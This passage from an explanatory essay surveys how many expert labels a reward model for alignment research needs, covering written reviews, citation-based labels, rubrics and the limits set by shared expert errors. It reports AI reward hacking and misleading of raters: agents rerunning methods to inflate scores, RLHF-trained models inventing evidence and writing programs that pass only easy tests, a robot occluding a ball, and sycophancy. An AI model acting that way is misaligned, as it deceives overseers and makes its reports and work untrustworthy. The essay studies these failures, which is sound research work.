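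Whether fewer labels mean fewer hours depends on how long a detailed review takes. If direct scoring takes six minutes per plan and detailed reviews require a tenth as many labels, they save no time once each one takes an hour. A human could easily need that long to write a report as detailed as Opus's.

### What the writing contributes

The argument for detailed reviews is that a number conveys little information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and even a score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* calls this the scalar bottleneck of reinforcement learning and surveys methods that use the evaluator's explanations directly.

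Researchers had already shown that small amounts of written feedback could be useful. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri et al., 2023) fine-tuned an open model on about 1,000 records of written human feedback. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) had models revise their outputs in response to human comments and then trained them on the revisions, which improved summarization and programming. Neither result shows that a reward model trained on comments stays reliable during a long run of reinforcement learning.

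Ye and Benton's story experiment tested this. The reward model that failed within 200 steps of every update was trained on 20,000 scores at the start and 10,000 more at each update. Reward models that started with only 3,000 full assessments were used for 500 steps between updates, and the policy trained with them still recovered about 80% of the gap.

The experts may not even have to give scores. In another version of the story experiment, the weaker grader saw the expert's comments on a story, but not the score, and used them to write its own assessment. Ye and Benton discarded the assessments that mentioned the comments and trained the grader to produce the rest without seeing the comments. With the smallest label budget, this worked as well as training the grader to copy the expert's full response. The method would suit human experts, who often find it easier to name a plan's faults than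 to choose between two close scores.

However, part of the advantage may come from the reward model's format. The version trained on scores produced a number immediately, while the others wrote out their reasoning before grading. Reasoning could make a grader harder to fool even if it learned nothing from the expert's comments.

Two studies with human critiques separate these effects better, because all the reward models they compare write a critique before choosing between two chatbot answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such models often make the right choice for the wrong reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26%, judged by whether their critiques included the main points of a human's critique. A model can easily guess right between two options, and training on preference labels then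 rewards the bad critique too. Right answers for the wrong reasons were rare in mathematics, because a model is unlikely to reach the correct answer by chance.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave the reward model extra credit when it chose correctly and its critique also matched the human's main points. This raised a small model's accuracy on new comparisons from 71.3% to 73.8%. They then trained one policy against this reward model and another against a reward model trained on preferences alone. AI judges preferred the first policy's answers 52% of the time and the second's 39%, with the rest ties. A modest gain in accuracy may therefore come with a larger gain in how well a reward model guides training.

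Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how well a new critique would match a human's, and used it to supervise the reward model on comparisons without human critiques. This worked as well as having human critiques for all the data, at least on tasks similar to those the critiques covered, as long as they kept updating the second model during training. When they used each human critique only on the comparison it was written for, the reward model did worse than with no critiques at all.

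*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took this further with a second model that learns from human critiques to list the points a good critique of a particular pair of answers should cover. This model then marks each point as covered, missing or wrong in the reward model's critique. The marks determine part of the reward, and they also guide a new attempt when all the reward model's attempts at a comparison have failed. Of 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 had human critiques. Compared with training on preferences alone, the method raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.2% for one reward model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for another. When the latter reward model received feedback on its critiques only for the 12,000 comparisons, its average was 67.4%, the same as with preferences alone. In this experiment, the human critiques improved accuracy only when the marking model also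 applied their standards to the other 48,000 comparisons.

Li and colleagues also tested 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 critiques. Accuracy improved with each increase, starting with the first 3,000. This is recent evidence that a few thousand human explanations can improve a much larger set of labels. It doesn't show that explanations can replace those labels, because the experiment kept all 60,000 preference labels throughout. Only Ye and Benton tested a replacement, and their explanations came from an AI model.

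### The labels spent on checking

A developer also needs expert judgments to test the reward model. Ye and Benton's main measure compares plans for the same proposal. They calculate each plan's advantage, which is its score minus the average for that proposal. They do this once with the expert's scores and once with the reward model's, then compute the correlation between the two. Reinforcement learning makes plans with a positive advantage more likely, so if the expert and the reward model tend to agree about which plans are above average, a small training step should also raise the expert's score.

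A precise measurement takes around 1,000 graded plans. For a weak correlation, the standard approximation of the margin of error at 95% confidence is 2/√n, where n is the number of independent samples. The margin is 0.2 with 100 plans, which is too wide to separate a fairly good reward model from a poor one, and about 0.06 with 1,000.

Checks during training are still needed even when the measurement is good. Ye and Benton used the correlation to predict how the expert's score would change, but their predictions were too optimistic, often showing a rise when the score was falling. One possible reason is that policies can collapse suddenly, for example by becoming incoherent, making up facts or writing far too much. In the experiment on plans, over-optimization was especially abrupt, and further updates often barely improved agreement between the reward model and the expert.

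The expert therefore has to score new plans throughout the run. Ten checks of 100 plans each would take another 1,000 graded plans. Together with one clean measurement of agreement, that adds 2,000 judgments to the 6,000 used for training, an increase of a third. The expert doesn't need to explain these extra judgments in writing, but still has to read every plan carefully enough to score it.

### From an AI expert to human experts

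Recovering the whole gap means that Haiku's plans met Opus's standards as well as if Opus had graded all of them, but alignment researchers might not rate them highly. Given how poorly models did in TASTE, high marks from Opus may be weak evidence of good research. The experiment tests only whether one grader can learn another's standards from a few thousand examples.

Human standards could be harder to learn than Opus's. Opus and Haiku come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, which may make Opus's reports easy for Haiku to imitate. Opus also followed the same instructions for every plan. Ye and Benton note that its comments and scores still varied considerably, but a group of researchers would also disagree about which problems matter and what counts as convincing evidence. If one expert rewards ambitious plans and another rewards cautious ones, the reward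 model needs more examples to learn a standard that represents both.

People would also write reviews differently from Opus, which could use tens of thousands of words for reasoning and comments on each plan and always followed the same format. A busy researcher might write three sentences, leave out faults that seem obvious, and become less thorough after the twentieth plan. Experts could instead dictate their comments and have an AI model arrange them into a report. That might come closer to what Ye and Benton's method needs, but nobody has tested whether such reports would train a reward model as well as Opus's.

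Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and runs with identical data but different random starting points varied a good deal. They consider this variation small compared with the differences between methods, which is reasonable for the contrast between 35% and full recovery. The exact label count is less certain, since a few more runs in the light setting might have shown that 3,000 initial plans are sometimes too few.

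The labels also covered a narrow set of subjects. In the first batch, the expert graded 3,000 plans for about 300 proposals, or around ten plans per proposal. This would save a human expert some reading, because they could study each proposal once and then judge ten responses to it, but the reward model learned what good plans look like for only those 300 proposals. The policy's improvement extended to 60 test proposals of the same kind, but a developer who wanted to score theoretical arguments or work on a new research agenda might have to collect another few thousand reviews.

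Finally, planning a first experiment is only one part of research. Haiku received a finished proposal and did not have to decide which problem was worth studying, although that choice is close to what TASTE tests. No one ran the experiments, so a plan could score well and still fail for a reason no reader would have noticed. Reviewers of completed papers can examine the results, but they also have to check whether the analysis and code support them. If 6,000 such reviews took three hours each, alignment researchers would have to spend 18,000 hours on them, almost as much time as went into all the human feedback for InstructGPT.

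## The view that other signals can replace most expert labels

Both estimates so far assume that experts supply the training labels. The third view is that a developer can train the reward model on cheaper signals, such as citations, the results of past experiments, labels from other AI models, and written criteria that a model can apply by itself. Experts would label only a few examples to set the standard, and check from time to time that the reward model still agrees with them.

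### Citations as preference labels

Researchers cite work that they find useful, so each citation is a small judgment that a developer can use without paying for it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, turned these judgments into preference labels. They took 2.1 million papers published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total, and they labeled that paper the better one. For example, a paper with 30 citations beats one with 20, but a pair with 100 and 80 is too close to use. They ended up with 720,341 pairs, about 14 times the number of prompts for which InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses.

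The resulting reward model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. The table shows the accuracy of a version with 30 billion parameters. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the more-cited paper in both orders of presentation.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
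| Papers published through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The peer-review result matters most here because reviewers are experts judging the work itself. But Tong and colleagues used only the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, and the median gap between paired papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so their test was much easier than ranking proposals from a single policy.

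The judge learned best from papers in the field it had to judge. Trained on only the 75,530 computer science pairs, it scored 82.7% on computer science, compared with 83.5% when trained on all 720,341 pairs. On physics, the computer-science-only version scored 70.9% and the full version scored 81.2%. GPT-5.4, which had no special training on citations, scored 87.5% on computer science, but it may have learned from other texts which of those papers became well known.

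Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025, the generator proposed eight follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three AI models preferred the trained generator's ideas to the original generator's 81.5% of the time. But a generator trained against the same judge before the judge had learned from citations won 73.0% of the time, so the citations accounted for only part of the improvement.

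No human expert compared the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The panel also answered the same question as the judge: which paper would get more citations. One sample abstract from the trained policy reports successful experiments in mathematics and programming that never took place. The original policy also invented results, but training on published abstracts gives a judge little basis for penalizing this, since nearly all of them report good results, while an honest research proposal has none to report.

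### What citations miss

The main objection to this method is that citations measure popularity. Tong and colleagues partly answer it with 541 pairs in which the same computer science professor was linked to both papers. The judge still outperformed the untrained model on these pairs, and on pairs with very similar topics, so it had learned more than which authors and subjects are famous. But popularity can mislead even when the authors and topic are the same. Many researchers will cite a technique that makes chatbots more useful without caring whether it makes AI safer, and a careful negative result may get very few citations.

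Parv Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025), in *TastyBench*, found citations much harder to predict. They ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly each gained citations in its first 15 months. They gave several models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a summary of each paper's core idea without its results, and all of them predicted the ranking poorly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525.

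This suggests that some of Scientific Judge's accuracy may come from the results reported in abstracts. The TastyBench papers were also harder to tell apart, since all had at least 20 citations and covered one narrow topic. In addition, none of the models had been trained on citations. Mahajan and colleagues call their measure flawed. It may reflect an author's prestige or access to computing power, and it leaves out failed projects. They also had no human score to compare it with.

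Citations also arrive late. The delay seems to do little harm to the first version of a reward model, because a judge trained on papers through 2024 was just as accurate on papers from 2025. The delay is a more serious problem for updates, because they need labels within weeks on the policy's latest outputs, which have no citations.

Alignment is a small field, so a citation judge for it would have to learn mostly from papers in the rest of machine learning. If alignment researchers had published 5,000 papers, and each could appear in only one pair, there would be at most 2,500 pairs, and fewer after removing close calls. Some relevant work also never becomes a citable paper. TastyBench, for example, is a forum post. The rest of machine learning is closer to alignment than computer science is to physics, but a judge trained on it would reflect the priorities of a field that mostly works on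 making AI more capable.

### Results of past experiments

Experimental results don't depend on popularity. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to extract pairs of competing methods from conference papers. Each pair came from a single paper that tested both methods on at least three benchmarks, and the method that won on more of them counted as better. After they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search earlier papers, its accuracy at predicting the better method in 1,585 newer pairs rose from 51.9% to 77%.

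They also asked 25 researchers to predict the outcomes of 45 difficult pairs in their own areas. Each prediction took about nine minutes. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs, and the model was right on 29. Forty-five pairs are too few to prove that the model was better, but the result suggests that expert opinion is a poor label for this kind of question, because a reward model trained on these predictions would learn the experts' mistakes. Where results exist, they may be both cheaper and more accurate than expert labels.

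There is less evidence on new ideas. The model was right on 21 of 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and a baseline, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Researchers spent 103 hours per idea finding out the true answers. Outcome labels therefore take little researcher time only if someone has already run the experiment or AI agents can run it.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) extended this approach to more than 2,600 records of AI experiments that averaged about 66 hours each on a high-end graphics processor. Models that could draw on these records were better at predicting which changes to an AI system would help. When these models chose an automated researcher's experiments, its best improvement was 15.8% larger. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) took its labels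 from public leaderboards. Its small fine-tuned models matched or beat much larger ones, but the paper did not establish how well the small models would choose among new ideas.

All of this helps only with research that ends in a score. Wen and colleagues removed papers that aimed to rethink or understand something rather than improve a result, and much alignment research has that aim. Their labels record which method scored higher on a benchmark, but not whether the benchmark measures anything important.

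### AI labels guided by human ones

A developer can also have AI models do most of the labelling, guided by human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a five-step method to do this with 40 million comparisons of chatbot answers. The comparisons varied in quality, and nearly all came from public datasets.

1. Human annotators check a set of comparisons. They may use search engines and AI assistants but make the final decision themselves.
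2. The developers train a reward model on AI-labelled comparisons and test it on the human-checked ones.
3. Wherever the reward model is wrong or unsure, a program finds up to eight similar comparisons that nobody has checked.
4. Several AI models label these, with similar human-checked examples in their instructions. The developers repeat the process for eight rounds, which produces about a million comparisons.
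5. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked comparisons, helps to filter the remaining tens of millions without further human work. A comparison can stay if its original label agrees with this model and with either the AI labellers or the first reward model.

The final training set contained 26 million comparisons. Liu and colleagues write that humans fully checked fewer than 500,000, so there were at least 52 comparisons for each human label. They also report that the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That is roughly 78,000 to 117,000 human labels, with between 220 and 330 final comparisons for each label. At no more than five minutes per label, the labeling took at most about 10,000 hours.

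Human checking improved the reward model far more than AI labelling did. In tests on the first round, AI labelling alone raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-checked examples to the AI models' instructions raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labelling alone. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, while labels from those who followed the full procedure, with search tools and written guidance for each comparison, improved it by 3.2.

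So far, this method has let developers get more out of each human label, but it hasn't reduced the number they collect. About 100,000 human labels is more than were used in most of the projects behind the conventional estimate. If the same ratios held on a smaller scale, 1,000 expert comparisons could guide between 52,000 and 330,000 AI labels, but there are reasons to doubt they would.

Chatbot answers are easier to check than research. About three quarters of the comparisons had a fairly objective answer, which an AI model could often find by searching the web or running code. On subjective comparisons, AI labellers agreed with the human labels 63% of the time without guidance and 84% with it. This is encouraging, but annotators had discarded comparisons they couldn't decide. The weak results Baig and colleagues found on TASTE suggest that AI labellers may start from a lower level on research.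 In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), the best model picked the right research or engineering option 59.7% of the time.

Labels from similar examples may also be less useful in research. If two users ask about the same historical event, the label for one pair of answers helps a lot in predicting the label for the other. But two proposals on detecting deception can use mostly the same methods and differ only in whether the control experiment makes sense.

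### Criteria that experts write once

An expert who rejects 50 plans for lacking a control experiment makes the same judgment 50 times. With a rubric, the expert could write down the requirement once and have a model check for it in every plan. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion a weight and calculates the reward from the criteria that an output meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

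If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a plan that meets the first and third gets a reward of 4/6, or 0.67. Checking whether a mathematical answer is correct is the special case with a single criterion. Rubrics can also supplement such checks, for instance by penalizing bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

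The clearest test in research planning used no expert labels for training. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used an AI model to extract a research goal and a list of criteria for a good plan from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. Another model cut each list down to ten criteria. The policy was given only the goal and wrote a plan, which a copy of the original policy then graded using the criteria. The copy was no more capable than the policy, but checking a plan against a list is easier than writing a plan. At half an hour per goal, experts would have needed more than 3,400 hours to write the lists.

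Goel and colleagues also wrote seven general guidelines that applied to every plan, such as having no overlooked flaws and a well-justified rationale. They based these partly on faults that earlier researchers had found in AI-written ideas. A plan met any of its ten criteria only if the relevant part followed all seven guidelines. The policy soon learned to write longer plans, which cover more criteria just by including more material, so Goel and colleagues penalized plans over a fixed length.

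Machine learning experts spent 225 hours on the final evaluation. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the criteria. This is the best evidence for the third view, because human experts confirmed an improvement made without their labels.

Ye and Benton's rubrics, by contrast, had no clear benefit for experiment plans. One likely reason is that Ye and Benton tried to express an expert's standards as general rules, while Goel and colleagues used a separate list of criteria for each goal, drawn from a paper that had already achieved it. Each list therefore contained part of the answer. An unsolved alignment problem has no such paper, so an expert would have to work out the criteria without knowing what will succeed. A plan that takes a better approach than the published one could also lose points for leaving out steps it doesn't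 need.

The method also starts after someone has chosen the goal. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave judgments of novelty and scientific value to human researchers. A reward model for alignment research would have to learn, among other things, to judge which problems are worth working on.

### Alignment research that benchmarks can score

For some alignment problems, a developer may not need a reward model of expert judgment. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the August 2026 experiment in which Claude trained other models to behave better. The experiment covered ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research,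 proposed training methods, tested them on a small model, and shared the results.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method also had to avoid a clear loss of general ability. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

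Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each set of benchmarks. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is more relevant evidence on the need for expert guidance.

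Experts did not have to rate any proposals for work of this kind, because running each one gave a better answer. Instead, people had to choose and check the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues read about 25 test questions and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered. Each of the ten failures needed at least three scored benchmarks and one hidden one, which comes to around 2,000 items, though each item takes far less time to read than a research proposal.

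Even here, the scores did not reflect every problem. The models trained with the best methods became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. These methods passed the test for lost ability because the test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance. Agents that optimized a single benchmark found methods that did not generalize. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

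Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their agents had nothing to optimize for failures that nobody has discovered, or that appear only in more capable models. No benchmark can score a proposal to look for such a failure, because the proposal's purpose is to find out what the benchmark should measure. Past papers are also little help in judging it, and an AI labeller would need expert examples to follow. A developer could still use cheaper signals to reject incoherent plans and predict the results of routine experiments, but would need experts to judge whether the remaining proposals address the right problem. Experts are also likely to be slowest, and to disagree most, on those proposals.

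## The view that no number of labels is enough

The fourth view is that no number of labels is enough, because experts share many mistakes about research. A developer can see when experts disagree about a proposal and ask more experts, but when they all make the same mistake, the labels look reliable and the reward model learns the mistake. A strong enough policy would then learn to write work that is convincing but wrong.

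### Mistakes with a pattern

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to go badly. Yudkowsky wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Errors without a pattern do much less harm. A neural network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty randomly chosen labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. But if raters consistently read a certain style of 7 as a 1, the network will learn to do the same, and extra labels will only make it more confident.

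OpenAI ran into this problem in 2017, when it used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to grasp a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people watching. Even a thousand more raters would have made the same mistake unless a second camera had shown them the hand from another angle.

Yudkowsky concluded that an AI system that perfectly learned and maximized human ratings would kill the people giving them. Critics reply that real training is far from perfect maximization, and that a model trained on a huge amount of human writing may learn what raters mean more easily than it learns their mistakes. A research reward model would still cause trouble even if it learned only some of the experts' mistakes.

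### Why alignment research may be hard to judge

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this concern to alignment research. It argues that the work of AI research agents could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not deliberately sabotaging anything.

Their argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give three examples from alignment research:

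- **Interpreting indirect measurements.** Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty in a test, and judge how much the result reveals.
- **Combining evidence.** Ten papers may each suggest that a model is safe, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong together.
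- **Choosing directions.** Someone has to decide which lines of research are worth pursuing. This is the closest of the three to what a reward model for proposals would do.

Whole fields have shared mistaken beliefs. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. A reward model trained on their judgments from 1880 would probably have given a low score to a proposal that rejected the aether, whether ten physicists supplied the labels or a thousand.

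Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to find than those in human research. Some may be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents trained against the same reward model also inherit the same biases, so a second agent's agreement is weak evidence. Reviewers will have more to read and less time for each item, and some arguments may be beyond human understanding.

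Training on human approval adds to the problem, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose that 100 plans are flawed, 80 in ordinary ways that reviewers notice 90% of the time and 20 in subtle ways that they notice 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 74 of the 100. If training eliminates those 74, the same reviewers would catch only about nine of the remaining 26. The research would be much better overall, but reviewers would be less likely to catch a plan that is flawed, so their approval would be much weaker evidence that a plan is sound.

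The paper argues from reasoning and examples, and does not measure how often alignment experts make the same mistake. It also sets a demanding goal, which is to reliably estimate the probability that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing its own aims. One shared mistake in that estimate could be catastrophic, whereas a reward model that ranks experiment plans could still be useful with many mistakes.

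### The mathematics of shared mistakes

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how much a decision-maker can learn from sources whose errors are correlated. Suppose that each expert's rating is the true quality of an output plus an error. The errors have variance s², and any two experts' errors have correlation c. To find the error variance of the average of n ratings, add up the n variances of s² and the n(n − 1) covariances of cs², then divide by n²:

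variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)cs²] / n² = s²(c + (1 − c)/n)

Adding experts shrinks the second term, (1 − c)/n, but does not change c. The table shows the remaining error variance as a percentage of s².

| Experts per output | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 20.8% | 50.5% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 50% |

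The same result can be expressed as a number of independent experts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* uses a formula in which n experts whose errors have correlation c are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. If c is 0.2, ten experts are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and no number of experts is equivalent to more than five.

Spreading the labels over more outputs doesn't avoid the limit, because a reward model trained on one label per output in effect averages the labels of similar outputs. If experts overrate every plan of a certain kind, averaging doesn't remove that error.

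A developer also can't find c by checking how well experts agree, because experts can agree either by being right or by making the same errors. In *IdeaScientist*, two experts' scores correlated at 0.56. If their errors were independent, true quality would account for 56% of the variation in each expert's scores, and the average score from enough experts would track true quality almost perfectly. If their errors correlated at 0.5, quality would account for only 12% of the variation, and the average score would correlate with true quality at just 0.46, even with unlimited experts. Both calculations assume that errors are unrelated to quality. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs some other evidence of which proposals were good.

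Training may still succeed when accuracy is limited. With c at 0.2 and the same agreement between experts, quality would account for about 80% of the variation in an unlimited panel's average. If quality and shared error are both normally distributed, an output that scores one point above the mean is on average about 0.8 points better, and shared error accounts for the rest. Selecting high-scoring outputs would still improve the research. The fourth view is right only if training increases the errors faster than it increases quality.

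### What unlimited labels would do

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze a reward model trained on unlimited preference labels. They ask when training makes an undesirable feature more common, and for light training the answer is approximately:

change in frequency = β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

Here p is how often the policy's outputs had the feature before training, and β is how strongly training favors high scores. The number of labels does not appear in the formula. Suppose experts overrate plans that cite famous papers. If 20% of plans cite them at the start, training will make such citations more common, but if none do, light training won't introduce them. Heavier training can behave differently, because a few outputs with extremely high scores can outweigh the average.

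Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user expressed a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers received the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, when a reward model picked the best of several answers written by a model, agreement with the false belief rose as the number of answers increased. It fell on the other questions, which were the majority. These reward models had learned from limited data, so some of the bias may have come from poor learning instead of the raters.

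The paper also derives a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. Applying it requires a way to detect such agreement, and a developer can build one only for a bias that somebody has noticed. Alignment experts could penalize irrelevant citations this way, but not a mistake they all make without knowing it.

### An experiment on misleading raters

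Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval can lead it to mislead real people. They used tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, an average of 34 per program.

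The question-answering model was trained with two reward models, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and a general one based on chatbot users' preferences. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so a program was instead rewarded if it passed the two easiest tests, because people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

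| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness did not improve much in any of the three cases and fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't careless. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct,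 correctness rose and people were misled much less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found serious problems with the question-answering results. The reward models never saw the passage, and the policy saw only its beginning during training, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had no way to learn the right answer and could improve its score only by being more persuasive. When the reviewers gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model.

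The review did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the setup with the task-specific reward model. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short. However, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the review, the reviewers say they would be surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The original authors reply there that they withheld the passage on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either. The reviewers accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal practice.

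The flaw may be as informative for a research reward model as the original finding. Experts who spend six minutes on a proposal, without running code or reading the earlier work, are like judges who see an argument without the passage. However many labels they produce, a model trained on them could learn to reward persuasive writing. The corrected experiment suggests that giving the judge more information can change the result, which supports spending more time on each label.

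*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements all became more common. This is evidence that ratings can rise while honesty falls, but it doesn't show that anyone believed the misleading statements.

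### Matching good human researchers

One reply is that a reward model only has to be as good as the people it learns from. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) focuses on AI systems that match top human experts, which could then help with harder problems. People already identify top researchers by reading their work, so ordinary human evaluation should be close to sufficient to reach that level. Anyone who thinks human researchers could solve alignment unaided must also think those researchers would recognize a solution.

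This reply applies to mistakes that human researchers already make. An AI system that shared the field's blind spots would be no worse in that respect than the field, and it could work much faster. The reply is strongest when the reward model only has to meet a low standard, such as rejecting plans with no control experiment, because shared mistakes about which research agenda will succeed hardly matter for that task.

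It does not cover mistakes that training introduces. Carlsmith points out that people usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research, which makes the colleague's work easier to trust. They may have no such evidence about an AI system trained to win approval. Carlsmith is more optimistic about experiments, which resemble ordinary science, than about conceptual research, where evaluators can do little except think about the argument.

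### Giving reviewers help

Another reply is that reviewers with better tools would miss less. Bowkis and colleagues mention training reviewers, requiring agents to point out their most important decisions, and holding structured discussions among experts. More ambitious methods split a hard judgment into easier ones, or have two AI systems debate so that a person can settle the question by checking a single disputed step.

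This kind of help works for mistakes that an expert would recognize once someone pointed them out, such as invented evidence or a file name that gives away a test. It is much less useful when experts have no reliable standard to apply. A debate about whether an experiment reveals a model's real aims may end in a question just as hard as the original. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods have no good way to combine many partial judgments whose errors are correlated.

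Assistance can also make reviewers' mistakes more alike. Suppose that an AI assistant halves each reviewer's error variance, but the reviewers all rely on the same assistant and c rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The lowest error variance that a large panel can reach then rises from 20% to 25% of the original s², and a panel of more than 11 people would do better without the assistant. Using several assistants from different developers might reduce this problem if the assistants make different mistakes.

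### Letting results correct the experts

Experiments can correct a mistake that every expert shares. In 1887, Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether. Believers in the aether could support that aim, but the result became evidence against the aether. A reward model could similarly favor a proposal for a bad reason and still lead to a useful discovery, if someone runs the experiment and takes the result seriously.

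Experimental results are valuable to a reward model because their errors are largely unrelated to the experts' errors. With c at 0.2, the average of ten experts has an error variance of 28% of s². Adding one experimental result that is as noisy as a single expert but independent of all ten lowers the variance to 22% of s² with the best weighting. Matching that with experts alone would take about 33 more of them.

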